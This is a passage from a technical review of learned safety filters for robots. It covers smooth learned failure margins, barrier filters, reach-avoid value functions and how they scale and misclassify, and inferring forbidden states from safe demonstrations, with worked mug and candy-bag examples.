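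A discount is only needed when the horizon is infinite. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) uses a finite horizon and extends it gradually during training, so the exact undiscounted value can spread backwards without a contraction. However, the value only covers failures within the chosen horizon. The method can still include the same kind of sign-preserving discount that El-Hajj and colleagues use.

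Chen and colleagues control the stability and accuracy of training with separate parameters. Each training target takes the worst margin over a random number of future steps, 100 on average in their main setting, and includes the critic's estimate of what follows with a probability that falls as the number of steps grows. That probability makes the update a contraction, while a separate parameter sets how far ahead the target extends. As this distance grows, the solution approaches the undiscounted value. However, the value they compute is for one fixed controller, so it predicts whether that controller will fail but doesn't show whether any controller could avoid the failure.

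None of these has replaced the original backup. Rao and colleagues still build on it in work from October 2026, and recover the safe set only in the limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Their method also uses the safety value as a cap on the task reward that the robot can expect, so they have to scale the margin to match the size of the rewards.

### Why a barrier filter needs a graded margin

Constant margins cause the most trouble in a barrier-type filter, because it has to compare the values of different actions. LatentCBF accepts an action $a$ in latent state $z$ if

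$$Q(z,a) - \epsilon \ \ge\ \alpha\,\big(Q(z,a_{\text{safe}}) - \epsilon\big),$$

where $a_{\text{safe}}$ is the fallback policy's action, $\epsilon$ is a small buffer for learning errors, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. The action must keep at least a share $\alpha$ of the safety that the robot could have if it acted as safely as possible.

Suppose the margins are 1 and −1 and the critic is perfect. Without a discount, $Q$ is 1 for any action after which the robot can still avoid failure, and −1 for any other. The condition accepts every action with a value of 1, even one that leaves the robot a single step from failure, and rejects the rest. The filter therefore intervenes at the same moment as a switch, whatever the value of $\alpha$. A discount doesn't help, because it gives intermediate values only to states from which the robot can no longer avoid failure.

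*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* shows this for a simulated car, using a grid solver to rule out learning errors. All the sampled actions had similarly high safety values with a classifier-style margin, but about half scored as less safe with a smooth margin, which gave the filter a basis for choosing which way to steer.

The filter tries out many actions and compares their scores. On the robot arm, it evaluates 7,600 candidates in about 10 milliseconds, nearly half of them blends of the controller's action and the fallback action. When the value function is flat, the filter can't rank these candidates. The paper describes the problem as one of poor gradients, but the filter doesn't compute a gradient when it runs.

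### How steep can the value function be?

The same paper proves a bound that links the steepness of the value function to that of the margin. The *Lipschitz constant* of a function is its steepest slope, meaning the largest change in output per unit of distance between two inputs. Let $L_\ell$ be this constant for the margin and $L_V$ for the discounted value function. Let $L_f$ be the constant for the dynamics, which is the largest factor by which one step can push two nearby states apart when the robot takes the same action in both. Then

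$$L_V \le K\,L_\ell, \qquad \text{where } K \text{ is the larger of } \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma L_f} \text{ and } 1, \text{ provided that } \gamma L_f < 1.$$

To see why, take two states $s$ and $\tilde s$ at a distance $d$ from each other, where $V(s)$ is the larger value. The minimum in the backup for $\tilde s$ picks one of two things:

- If it picks the margin, then $V(\tilde s) = \ell(\tilde s)$. Since $V(s)$ is never more than $\ell(s)$, the values differ by at most $L_\ell d$.
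- If it picks the next value, let the robot take in $\tilde s$ the action that is best in $s$. The two next states are at most $L_f d$ apart, so their values differ by at most $L_V L_f d$. Any other action that is better in $\tilde s$ only narrows the gap. The two original values then differ by at most $(1-\gamma)L_\ell d + \gamma L_V L_f d$.

Therefore $L_V$ is at most $L_\ell$ or at most $(1-\gamma)L_\ell + \gamma L_f L_V$. In the second case, collecting the $L_V$ terms gives $L_V(1-\gamma L_f) \le (1-\gamma)L_\ell$, and dividing by $1-\gamma L_f$, which requires $\gamma L_f < 1$, gives the bound.

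If the dynamics never push states apart, $L_f$ is at most 1 and the value function is no steeper than the margin. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $L_f = 1.04$, the factor $K$ is $0.05/0.012$, or about 4.2. At $L_f = 1.06$, the condition fails and the bound no longer applies.

Raising $\gamma$ to get an earlier warning makes the condition stricter. At LatentCBF's setting of $\gamma = 0.995$, $L_f$ has to be below about 1.005. Contact easily violates this condition, because a tiny difference in where a gripper touches a block can decide whether the block topples. LatentCBF acknowledges that the assumptions may fail in a latent space and that contact can make the bound weak. It uses the bound to motivate its method and claims no guarantee from it.

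The bound also shows only that a smooth margin is enough for a smooth value function under these conditions, whereas the paper's summary is that smooth value functions require smooth margins. Using margins of 1 and −1 gives better evidence for this requirement, since the undiscounted value function then has the same jump as the margin.

### Training a smoother margin

LatentCBF needs no labels beyond the usual yes or no. Its loss comes from the Wasserstein GAN, a method for training image generators in which one network learns to score real images above generated ones. Here the network scores safe latent states above failed ones, and there is no generator. The full loss is

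$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L} =\ & \lambda_{w}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{fail}}[\ell(z)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{safe}}[\ell(z)]\Big) \;+\; \lambda_{gp}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat z}\Big[\big(\|\nabla \ell(\hat z)\| - \beta\big)^2\Big] \\
& +\; \lambda_{\text{sign}}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{safe}}\big[\text{ReLU}(-\ell(z))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{fail}}\big[\text{ReLU}(\ell(z))\big]\Big),
\end{aligned}
$$

where each $\mathbb{E}$ is an average and the three $\lambda$s are weights.

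The $\lambda_w$ term rewards a large difference between the average safe score and the average failure score. On its own, it would drive the scores apart without limit.

The *gradient penalty*, weighted by $\lambda_{gp}$, prevents this. Training picks a safe latent state, a failed one, and a random point $\hat z$ on the line between them, then penalises the network if its slope at $\hat z$ differs from a target $\beta$. The margin therefore has to rise steadily from failure to safety, without jumping at the boundary. Limiting the slope also limits how much one wrong label can distort the margin around it.

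These two parts don't determine where zero lies, because adding 5 to every score would change neither of them. The sign loss, weighted by $\lambda_{\text{sign}}$, sets the zero by penalising negative scores on safe states and positive scores on failures. It is the earlier hinge loss with $\delta = 0$. A positive $\delta$ is no longer necessary, because giving every state the same score would not lower the first part of the loss and would incur the gradient penalty.

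The weights need some tuning. If $\lambda_w$ is too high, the margin becomes steep again despite the penalty. The researchers chose $\beta$ from the network's average slope at the start of training, adjusted $\lambda_w$ so that scores stayed roughly between −1 and 1, and then raised $\lambda_{\text{sign}}$ until the classification was accurate. Accuracy stayed high over a wide range of weights.

The resulting margin is smooth, but it isn't a distance to failure. The penalty controls how much the margin changes per unit of distance in the latent space, and the encoder determines what that distance means. On the robot arm $\beta$ was 0.02, so two latent states have to be about 50 units apart for their margins to differ by 1. Nothing makes those 50 units correspond to centimetres, the tilt of the bag or the time left before a spill. A change in lighting could move the latent state as far as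 a dangerous tilt does. The labels record only whether candy is on the table, so no loss function can extract from them how close a safe frame came to a spill. The researchers could have compared the margin with the true distance to the obstacles in the car simulation, but they measured the margin's smoothness and classification accuracy instead.

### What the smoother margin changed

The simulated car had to pass two round obstacles, and the labels came from the simulator. Over 100 trajectories without a filter, the largest jump in the margin within a single time step averaged 1.2 for the ordinary classifier and 0.17 for the gradient-penalised one. The F1 score was 0.981 for the ordinary classifier and 0.991 for the penalised one, so the smoother margin didn't reduce overall accuracy.

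The classifier mislabelled fewer safe frames as failures (0.6% of all frames, down from 2.5%) but more failures as safe (1.0%, up from 0.63%). Failures made up only about one frame in seven, so it missed about 7% of them, up from about 5%. Missing a failure is the worse error for a safety filter, but the increase does not show in the F1 score because the score treats safe frames, which are far more common, as the positive class.

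The researchers then ran both types of filter with both margins. They measured how far the filter moved the car's turning rate, which could range from −2 to 2, on those steps where it intervened:

| Margin | Average correction, switch | Average correction, barrier | Reduction | Trajectories without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 1.5 | 1.3 | 13% | 97% with either filter |
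| Gradient-penalised | 2.0 | 1.1 | 45% | 100% with either filter |

Without a filter, only 41% of trajectories avoided a collision. The 45% reduction is the paper's headline result for the simulation, but the two percentages have different baselines because the switch's average correction rose from 1.5 to 2.0 with the penalised margin. This makes the improvement look bigger. Between the two barrier filters, the penalty reduced the average correction from 1.3 to 1.1, or about 15%. The corrections also varied a lot, with standard deviations of about 1. The average covers only the steps with an intervention, so a filter that makes many small corrections can have a low average even if its corrections add up to more.

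Varying $\alpha$ gives more direct evidence for the argument about flat value functions. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.95 should make the filter intervene earlier and more gently. The average correction fell from 1.3 to 1.1 with the penalised margin but stayed at 1.3 with the ordinary classifier.

The results on a real robot arm are stronger. The task was again to lift an open bag of candy, this time Skittles, without a spill. The controller was a *diffusion policy*, a neural network that had learned to imitate human demonstrations. The researchers had deliberately included demonstrations that grasp the closed end of the bag, so the policy sometimes did so too. They tested three starting positions, with 20 trials from each:

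| Filter | Spilled | Stalled without lifting the bag | Lifted without a spill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 0 | 23 |
| Switch, penalised margin | 0 | 37 | 23 |
| Barrier, ordinary margin | 0 | 37 | 23 |
| Barrier, penalised margin | 0 | 12 | 48 |

The success rate rose from 38% to 80% with both the barrier filter and the smooth margin. Replacing either one resulted in 25 fewer successful lifts, so the improvement required both. All three filters prevented every spill, so the smoother margin helped the robot finish its task more often but had no measurable effect on safety.

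Most of the gain came from one starting position, where the unfiltered policy always spilled the candy. The switch produced 2 safe lifts in 20 trials there, and LatentCBF produced 20. From a second position, the policy was already safe and no filter interfered. From the third, where the policy's grasps were sometimes safe and sometimes unsafe, LatentCBF completed 8 lifts and stalled 12 times. The researchers attribute the stalls to the filter pushing the arm into positions absent from the policy's demonstrations. Three starting positions are too few to tell which of these outcomes is typical.

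A smooth margin also wasn't enough. Reinforcement learning normally trains the critic on the fallback policy's actions, and a fallback policy that never lifts the bag provides no experience of lifting. The barrier filter then has to score the actions the critic was trained on least. LatentCBF therefore draws half of the imagined training episodes from the task policy. In a separate test, the arm followed a fixed diagonal lift that always spilled the candy without a filter. The full method removed the upward part of the motion and slid the bag along the table. A version with the same smooth margin but without the mixed training data moved erratically and spilled the candy in 20% of trials.

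## What changes when the robot must also reach a goal?

A robot can avoid spilling the candy by never lifting the bag. Two of the filters in the Skittles test stalled in most trials, and the safety value function doesn't penalize stalling, because the margin stays positive while the arm is motionless. A task that also requires lifting the bag needs a second set of states, the *target set*, and a second margin $g(s)$, which is positive inside the target set and negative outside it. For the candy, the target set could be the states in which the bag is off the table. Reaching the target set without entering the failure set on the way is a *reach-avoid problem*.

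### The reach-avoid backup

For each moment in a possible future, take the target margin at that moment and the worst failure margin up to then, and keep the smaller of the two. The future's score is its best such moment, and the value is the best score that any policy can achieve:

$$V(s) = \sup_\pi\ \max_{t \ge 0}\ \min\Big\{g(s_t),\ \min_{k \le t}\ \ell(s_k)\Big\}, \qquad s_0 = s.$$

This is positive when some policy brings the robot into the target set with no failure beforehand. The version that looks one step ahead, and the discount that lets reinforcement learning solve it, come from Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*:

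$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max\big\{g(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a))\big\}\Big\}.$$

The inner max takes the larger of the value of stopping now and the value of continuing. If the robot is already in the target set, $g(s)$ is positive and later states no longer matter. Otherwise the value comes from the best next state. The outer min caps the result at the present failure margin, so a robot that has already spilled the candy gets a negative value however well it lifts the bag afterwards.

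A negative value now means only that the robot cannot finish safely. If the bag is out of the arm's reach, the state has a negative value even though nothing bad will happen. A positive value also does not guarantee safety after the robot reaches the goal. Hsu and colleagues point out that the robot may be able to reach the target before a failure that is unavoidable in the long run. This would happen if the target were a tray on the wet part of the counter and the mug slid across it and off the edge.

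The remedy is to choose a target set that the robot can stay inside forever. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues, 2026) notes that the robot can then also stay forever within the larger set of states from which it can reach the target safely.

### Discounting now errs towards caution

The discounted backup mixes in the score the robot would get if the episode ended now:

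$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\min\{\ell(s),\,g(s)\} + \gamma\,\min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max\big\{g(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a))\big\}\Big\}.$$

In the avoid-only problem, mixing in the present margin could raise the value of a state that cannot avoid failure above zero, but when the robot must also reach a goal, it can only lower the value, because $\min\{\ell, g\}$ is never larger than the term it is mixed with. Hsu and colleagues prove that, for any $\gamma$ below 1, every state with a positive discounted value can reach the target safely, and that under mild conditions the set of these states grows to the correct set as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

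The proof covers the exact solution, but a trained network can still predict a safe arrival that its own policy fails to achieve. In a simulated moon landing, the network's rate of these false successes was 20%. For a simulated car, running the policy in the simulator before trusting the prediction removed such errors. This check is only as reliable as the simulator, which is a serious limit when the simulator is a learned world model.

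### Two classifiers, one scale

The minimum of two numbers is positive only if both are positive, and the maximum is positive if either is. So whether the undiscounted $V$ is positive depends only on which margins are positive. Multiplying $\ell$ by 5 or $g$ by 100 can change the size of $V$ but not its sign.

The discounted backup averages positive and negative numbers, so their sizes matter. Suppose the target margin is $a$ inside the target set and $-b$ outside it, and the failure margin is $c$ on every safe state. A target state where the robot can stay then has the value $m = \min\{a, c\}$. One step further away, the value is $-(1-\gamma)b + \gamma m$, and repeating this for $N$ steps gives

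$$V_N = (m+b)\,\gamma^N - b.$$

The robot can reach the goal safely from all of these states, but $V_N$ is positive only when $\gamma^N$ exceeds $b/(m+b)$. With all three constants at 1 and $\gamma = 0.95$, a goal 13 steps away counts as reachable and a goal 14 steps away does not. Multiplying both margins by the same positive number multiplies $V_N$ by that number and does not change its sign, but scaling only one margin can change the sign.

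Suppose a robot has to push a mug along a dry counter onto a tray. It can hold the mug in any state or push it one state further, and pushing it off the tray drops it on the floor. People label photographs twice, once for "on the floor" and once for "on the tray", and a separate classifier learns from each set of labels. Both classifiers get every sign right. The failure classifier happens to give scores of 0.2 and −0.2, while the target classifier gives 1 and −1. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the values are:

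| State | ℓ | g | V, no discount | V, discounted | V, discounted, with ℓ multiplied by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, three pushes away | 0.2 | −1 | 0.2 | −0.13 | 0.46 |
| 2, two pushes away | 0.2 | −1 | 0.2 | −0.03 | 0.62 |
| 3, one push away | 0.2 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| 4, on the tray | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 5, on the floor | −0.2 | −1 | −1 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

For example, state 3 gets $0.1 \times (-1) + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.08$, and state 2 gets $0.1 \times (-1) + 0.9 \times 0.08 = -0.028$. The mismatched scores make the tray look unreachable from states 1 and 2. Multiplying the failure scores by 5 puts both classifiers on the same scale and corrects the signs for these two states. This requires no new labels and doesn't change either decision boundary.

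The simplest way to get a common scale is to replace each classifier's output with 1 or −1. Dividing each output by its typical size on held-out frames also gives a common scale and keeps the scores graded. Even with a common scale, the limit on distance still depends on $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.9999$, the scores in the table would work up to about 1,800 steps from the tray and the rescaled ones up to about 6,900, so the mismatch would matter only for very long tasks.

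Margins written by hand can have the same problem. In *Robots that Suggest Safe Alternatives*, Jeong, Chen and Bajcsy (2024) train a reach-avoid value network to tell whether a robot can carry out a person's request, so that the robot can propose another goal if it can't. For their simulated vehicle, the failure margin is the distance to the walls, but the target margin is 0.25 minus the squared distance to the goal, which is never above 0.25 and falls to −15.75 at a distance of 4. They raise $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.9999 during training, which makes the mismatch matter much less.

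Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, avoid the problem by discounting only the future value:

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max\big\{g(s),\ \gamma \max_a V(f(s,a))\big\}\Big\}.$$

They prove that this is a contraction and that its solution is positive on the correct set for every $\gamma$. They also include a worst-case disturbance, which the mug example doesn't need. With the unscaled scores in that example, states 3, 2 and 1 get values of 0.18, 0.16 and 0.15. As with El-Hajj and colleagues' backup, values shrink towards zero with distance from the goal, so a learned critic may confuse a distant goal with an unreachable one.

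### When the goal is out of reach

With margins of 1 and −1, the backup of Hsu and colleagues has a worse defect, because it gives a robot that can't reach its goal the same score whether it stays safe or fails. Suppose the robot can no longer reach the tray but can still hold the mug safely. Holding the mug forever scores −1, because $g$ stays at −1, and dropping it on the floor also scores −1. Training a policy on this value therefore does not favor holding the mug over dropping it, with or without the discount.

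Li and colleagues' version distinguishes holding the mug forever from dropping it. Holding it forever gets a value of 0, because the −1 shrinks with each step of waiting, while a mug on the floor stays at −1. In *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026) instead change the task so that the robot succeeds by reaching the target before a deadline or by staying safe until then. We then can't tell from a positive value whether the robot will finish or only wait. A third option is to keep the avoid-only value function as the safety filter and use the reach-avoid value only to choose among the actions that pass the filter.

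### Four ways a label can be wrong

With two classifiers there are four possible errors:

| Error | What the label gets wrong | Effect on the backup |
|---|---|---|
| False success | An unfinished state counts as the goal | The inner max ignores everything that happens next |
| Missed success | A goal state counts as unfinished | The robot carries on, or the goal looks unreachable |
| False-safe | A true failure counts as safe | A route through the failure can count as a success |
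| False-unsafe | A safe state counts as a failure | The outer min blocks every route through that state |

A false success can make the robot stop in a state from which it can't avoid failure. In the first mug example, state 3 on the wet patch has a failure margin of 2 and a best future value of −1. If the target classifier mistakes it for the tray and outputs 1, the backup gives $\min\{2, \max\{1, -1\}\} = 1$. The robot then pushes the mug from the dry wood onto the wet patch and treats the task as finished. The outer min catches failures that have already happened, but not unavoidable ones that are still to come. A separate avoid-only filter would block the push, because its value function doesn't use the target labels.

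A missed success is usually less harmful, because the robot needs to find only one state that the classifier recognises. But until it finds one, the robot keeps moving when it should have stopped, and it could knock over what it has just put down. False-safe errors matter less than in the avoid-only problem when the failure rules out the goal. A mug on the floor can't reach the tray, so the value stays negative even if the failure classifier misses the fall. Spilled candy doesn't prevent the arm from lifting the bag, so a missed spill can cause a failure to be counted as a success.

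*RoboStep* (2026) compared the effects of the two success errors on robots trained by reinforcement learning on simulated tasks. A "gate" judged whether each step of a task was complete. With no gate errors, the robots succeeded in 94.0% of attempts. Success fell to 21.8% when the gate wrongly accepted 30% of incomplete steps, but only to 66.0% when it wrongly rejected 30% of completed steps. The robot can try again after a wrong rejection, but it can't return to a step that the gate wrongly accepted. The gap may be smaller for a task with a single goal, because there is no next step for a wrong acceptance to affect.

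Training can also make false successes more common than they were in the labelled data, because the robot learns to seek whatever scores well. *CriticHack* (2026) trained robots to open a drawer, using either the true outcome or a learned visual judge as the reward. Training on the judge from *Robometer* (2026) raised the success rate but also produced 9.2 percentage points more failures involving the wrong object than training on the true outcome. With a second judge, the difference was 9.7 points. The inner max in the reach-avoid backup creates the same incentive, since one state mistaken for a goal raises the value of every state that can safely lead to it.

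Raising the threshold for declaring success reduces false successes but misses more real ones. *Robometer* ends an episode when its success score passes 0.6. *PAKT* (2026), which trains a separate image classifier for each of four assembly tasks, requires 0.85. The *RoboStep* results favour a higher threshold, at least when the robot can try again.

### Target margins learned from data

Wang, Bowden and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation*, learn a value from recordings labelled only for task completion. Goal states get 1 and all others get −1 (with the paper's signs converted), so a state $k$ steps before the goal has the value $2\gamma^k - 1$. Like the value that Chen and colleagues compute, this value applies to one fixed controller.

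Their main difficulty is that a recording cut off by the time limit just before the robot reaches the goal looks the same as one in which the robot would never have reached it. They therefore learn values from the successful recordings first, then use those values as the target margin for similar states in the recordings that ran out of time.

In *Back on Track*, Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this value to rescue a robot that has stopped making progress. When the value gets too low, a planner searches a world model for a short correction and then hands control back. For each of ten simulated kitchen tasks, they trained the value on 200 recordings that the simulator had labelled as successes or failures. Over 3,000 paired trials, the success rate rose from 72.6% to 81.5%. The corrections rescued 369 attempts that would have failed and ruined 102 that would have succeeded. On a real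 arm opening a lunchbox, the success rate rose from 40% (120 trials) to 60% (50 trials).

On four of the simulated tasks, they also tested a latent safety filter adapted to task completion. It reduced average success from 65.2% to 59.2%, while their method reached 80.9%. They explain that the filter's fallback policy learns to keep the goal reachable, so it has little guidance once the goal is already unreachable.

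The method has no failure margin. On a task with a wine bottle, the world model predicted grasps that didn't happen, and the robot sometimes tipped the bottle over. The planner's objective didn't penalize a toppled bottle more than any other unfinished state.

Fontanari and colleagues use both kinds of label and avoid the scaling problem by learning the probability that a given policy reaches the target before failing. A failure state has value 0, a target state has value 1, and any other state takes the average value of the states that follow it. When they trained the same network on failures alone for a simulated hopping robot, it classified every state as unsafe, including the 23.6% that were safe, because no label raised any state's value.

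They then used the full version to decide when a backup policy should take over from a faster one. At the noise level used in training, the robot completed an average of 97.2 runs in 100, compared with 90.8 without the backup. The method assumes that every run eventually ends in success or failure, so it doesn't cover a robot that stalls forever. It also scores average risk, so a threshold of 0.99 accepts an action with a 1% chance of a spill. The yes/no checks came from the simulator's exact state, so it is unclear how well the method would work with image classifiers.

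Little of this work learns both sets from human labels. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. Its planner learns from successful and failed attempts at tasks, recorded while people operated a robot arm, but it too learns a single success probability instead of two margins. In simulation, the full system inserted plugs successfully in 61.1% of attempts, compared with 50.0% for a version without failure data, and packed drawers in 75.2%, compared with 66.3%. That version also ranked plans by the language model's confidence instead of a learned value, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the failure labels.

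Their failure label covers states from which the robot can't recover as well as violations of the instruction, so part of the unsafe set has to come from the labeller instead of the backup.

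## How can a failure set be inferred from safe demonstrations?

The failure classifiers described so far all learned from recordings that include failures. Some failures, such as a car hitting a pedestrian, are too harmful to cause just to collect data. But people do many of the same tasks safely every day, and recordings of them contain some evidence about what they were avoiding. *Inverse constraint learning* tries to infer the forbidden states from demonstrations that never enter them.

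If a person never puts a mug on one part of a counter, we learn little, because people leave most of a counter unused. We learn more if the shortest route for the mug crosses that part and the person goes around it. To recognise a detour, the robot has to know what the person was trying to achieve, usually expressed as a reward or cost for each route. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that most methods assume a known reward because many combinations of reward and constraint can otherwise explain the same behaviour. For example, the person might have been avoiding a hot plate, or might have wanted to pass the sink.

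### Working out which cells are unsafe

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) divides the space into cells and treats the problem as a logic puzzle. Suppose a person slides a mug across a counter with ten cells. Each move takes it one cell left, right, forward or back, and the person tries to use as few moves as possible. The mug stays wherever the person leaves it, so the failure set and the unsafe set are the same here.

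| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Front row | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

In the first demonstration, the person moves the mug from cell 1 to cell 4 through cells 6, 7, 8 and 9, which takes five moves. The direct route through cells 2 and 3 takes only three. Let $O_i$ be 1 if cell $i$ is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Every cell on the demonstrated route must be safe, and at least one cell on the cheaper route must be unsafe, or the person would have taken it:

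$$O_1 + O_6 + O_7 + O_8 + O_9 + O_4 = 0, \qquad O_1 + O_2 + O_3 + O_4 \ge 1.$$

Since $O_1$ and $O_4$ are zero, the second condition becomes $O_2 + O_3 \ge 1$. At least one of cells 2 and 3 is unsafe, but we can't tell which.

In the second demonstration, the person moves the mug from cell 3 to cell 5 through cell 4. No better route exists, so this only adds the constraint $O_3 + O_4 + O_5 = 0$. But since cell 3 is therefore safe, cell 2 must be the unsafe one.

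| | Provably safe | Provably unsafe | Undetermined | Possible unsafe sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first demonstration | 1, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9 | none | 2 and 3 (at least one is unsafe), 5, 10 | 12 |
| After both | 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 2 | 10 | 2 |

On a larger grid, an integer-programming solver tests each unvisited cell. It sets the cell to safe and checks whether any assignment of zeros and ones still meets every condition. No assignment does when cell 2 is safe, so cell 2 must be unsafe. Cell 10 can be either safe or unsafe, because neither demonstration visits it and no lower-cost route crosses it.

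The lower-cost routes provide much of the information. In Chou and colleagues' example, a 5×5 grid with four demonstrations, the safe routes alone leave 256 possible unsafe sets, and adding the lower-cost routes reduces these to three. The three sets differ only in two cells, at least one of which is unsafe. No further task could distinguish them, because no lower-cost route passes through just one of those cells.

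A real robot has too many possible lower-cost trajectories to list, so the method samples them. It starts from the demonstration, picks a random direction in the space of trajectories, and moves a random distance in that direction while keeping the trajectory physically possible and lower in cost than the demonstration. A long trajectory can pass through dozens of cells, any of which could be the unsafe one. The method therefore also varies short stretches of the demonstration and keeps the rest fixed, which narrows down where the unsafe cell must be.

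The method can only prove a state unsafe if the robot could reach it from a safe state in one time step, so it learns at most the outer shell of the unsafe set. A complete shell would be enough to keep the robot out, but the learned one often has gaps. Along a straight wall, for example, a shorter route that enters the wall usually passes through several unsafe cells, and the method can't prove that any particular one of them is unsafe.

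These proofs assume that the expert chose the lowest-cost safe route. If the person used the front row out of habit, the solver would still "prove" that cell 2 is unsafe, which is a false-unsafe error. If we know that the expert's cost is at most $1+\delta$ times the lowest possible, we can avoid this error by keeping only alternatives that cost less than the demonstration's cost divided by $1+\delta$. The mug's direct route qualifies if $3 < 5/(1+\delta)$, so the conclusion holds for any $\delta$ below about 0.67. For demonstrations from people steering a simulated car, Chou and colleagues treated routes below 90% of the demonstrated cost as certainly unsafe and gave the rest lower probabilities of being unsafe. The error was higher than in their other experiments.

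The grid is also a serious limitation in high dimensions, as it was for computing the value function. Sometimes a single feature can replace the full state. From one drive across simulated hills, the method recovered the exact slope limit that constrained the vehicle, because it only had to divide the slope into cells. With a 544-dimensional latent state, this approach works only if someone already knows which feature matters.

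### Choosing the most likely constraint

The solver gives no reason to prefer one of the remaining possibilities over another. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank them by how well they explain the demonstrations. They assume a noisy expert who usually takes good routes and occasionally takes worse ones. If $C$ is the set of forbidden states or actions and $R(\xi)$ is the total reward of route $\xi$, then

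$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)} \ \text{ if } \xi \text{ avoids } C, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise},$$

where $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over all routes that avoid $C$. Forbidding a cell removes routes from this sum, so every remaining route becomes more likely. The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without removing any demonstrated route.

For the mug, let each move cost 1 and consider only routes from cell 1 to cell 4 that take at most five moves and never repeat a cell. The one direct route has weight $e^{-3}$, and each of the six detours has weight $e^{-5}$. With nothing forbidden, the direct route has a probability of 55% and each detour about 7%. Forbidding cell 2 removes the direct route and four detours, which account for 85% of the probability. The probability of the demonstrated route then rises from about 7% to 50%. Forbidding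 cell 3 would improve the fit equally, but the second demonstration passes through that cell.

Forbidding every cell that no demonstration visits always gives the highest likelihood, even if some of those cells are safe. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one constraint at a time, starting with the one that removes the most probability, and stop when the next one would improve the fit by less than a threshold. If the threshold were low enough, the algorithm would forbid cell 10 on almost no evidence. A few longer routes from cell 3 to cell 5 pass through that cell, so forbidding it makes the second demonstration slightly more likely. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another remedy, which is to penalise the size of the forbidden set.

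Scobee and Sastry saw this effect in a 9×9 simulated grid. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the fit was excellent but many of the inferred constraints were false. They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on a floor, and learned the reward from walks across the same floor without the obstacle. The algorithm identified the obstacle but also marked three free cells as forbidden.

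This method can still work if the expert sometimes takes an inefficient route, but not if the expert breaks the rule even once. If a single demonstration crosses cell 2, the algorithm can never forbid that cell, which is a false-safe error. The method also needs the correct reward and assumes that each action has a predictable result. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends this work to continuous states by learning a constraint function instead of choosing cells from a list.

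### A game between a policy and a constraint

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) avoids both the grid and the list of routes by setting up a two-player game. In what follows, $J(\pi, f)$ is the expected total of a function $f$ along the trajectories of a policy $\pi$, $r$ is the known reward, and $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. The cost $c$ should be high in forbidden states, so $-c$, like the margin $\ell$, should be low there.

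The *policy player* looks for as much reward as possible while incurring no more cost than the expert:

$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi, r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi, c) \le J(\pi_E, c).$$

The *constraint player* looks for the cost function that best separates the policies found so far, $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$, from the expert:

$$\max_c\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[J(\pi_i, c) - J(\pi_E, c)\Big],$$

minus a term that keeps $c$ from changing too abruptly between rounds. With only the first mug demonstration, the policy player begins with no constraint and pushes the mug straight through cells 2 and 3. The constraint player responds by giving those two cells a high cost. In the next round, the policy player takes the front row, as the expert did, and the constraint player has nothing left to separate. Both cells are now forbidden, although the demonstration only implies that at least one of them should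 be.

In this implementation, the constraint player is a neural network that learns to give one value to states from the policy player and the opposite value to states from the expert. The image classifier was trained the same way, but with labelled failures in place of the policy player's states. Many of the policy player's states are safe, so the training labels contain false-unsafe errors from the start.

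With a single task, these errors can take over. If the policy player explores enough to visit every reachable state, the constraint player gains by forbidding everything the expert didn't visit. Kim and colleagues therefore use $K$ tasks with different rewards and one shared constraint:

$$\max_c\ \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big[J(\pi^k, c) - J(\pi_E^k, c)\Big].$$

Here $\pi^k$ is the policy player's solution to task $k$ and $\pi_E^k$ is the expert's. The expert may have no reason to visit a cell on one task but pass through it on another, showing that it is safe, as the second mug demonstration did for cell 3.

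They tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze whose walls it could walk through with a penalty. The demonstrations covered ten tasks, each with its own goal. The game approximately recovered the walls when trained on all ten tasks, but when trained on only one, it learned false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten separate constraints and then combining them also failed, so the tasks have to share one constraint during training.

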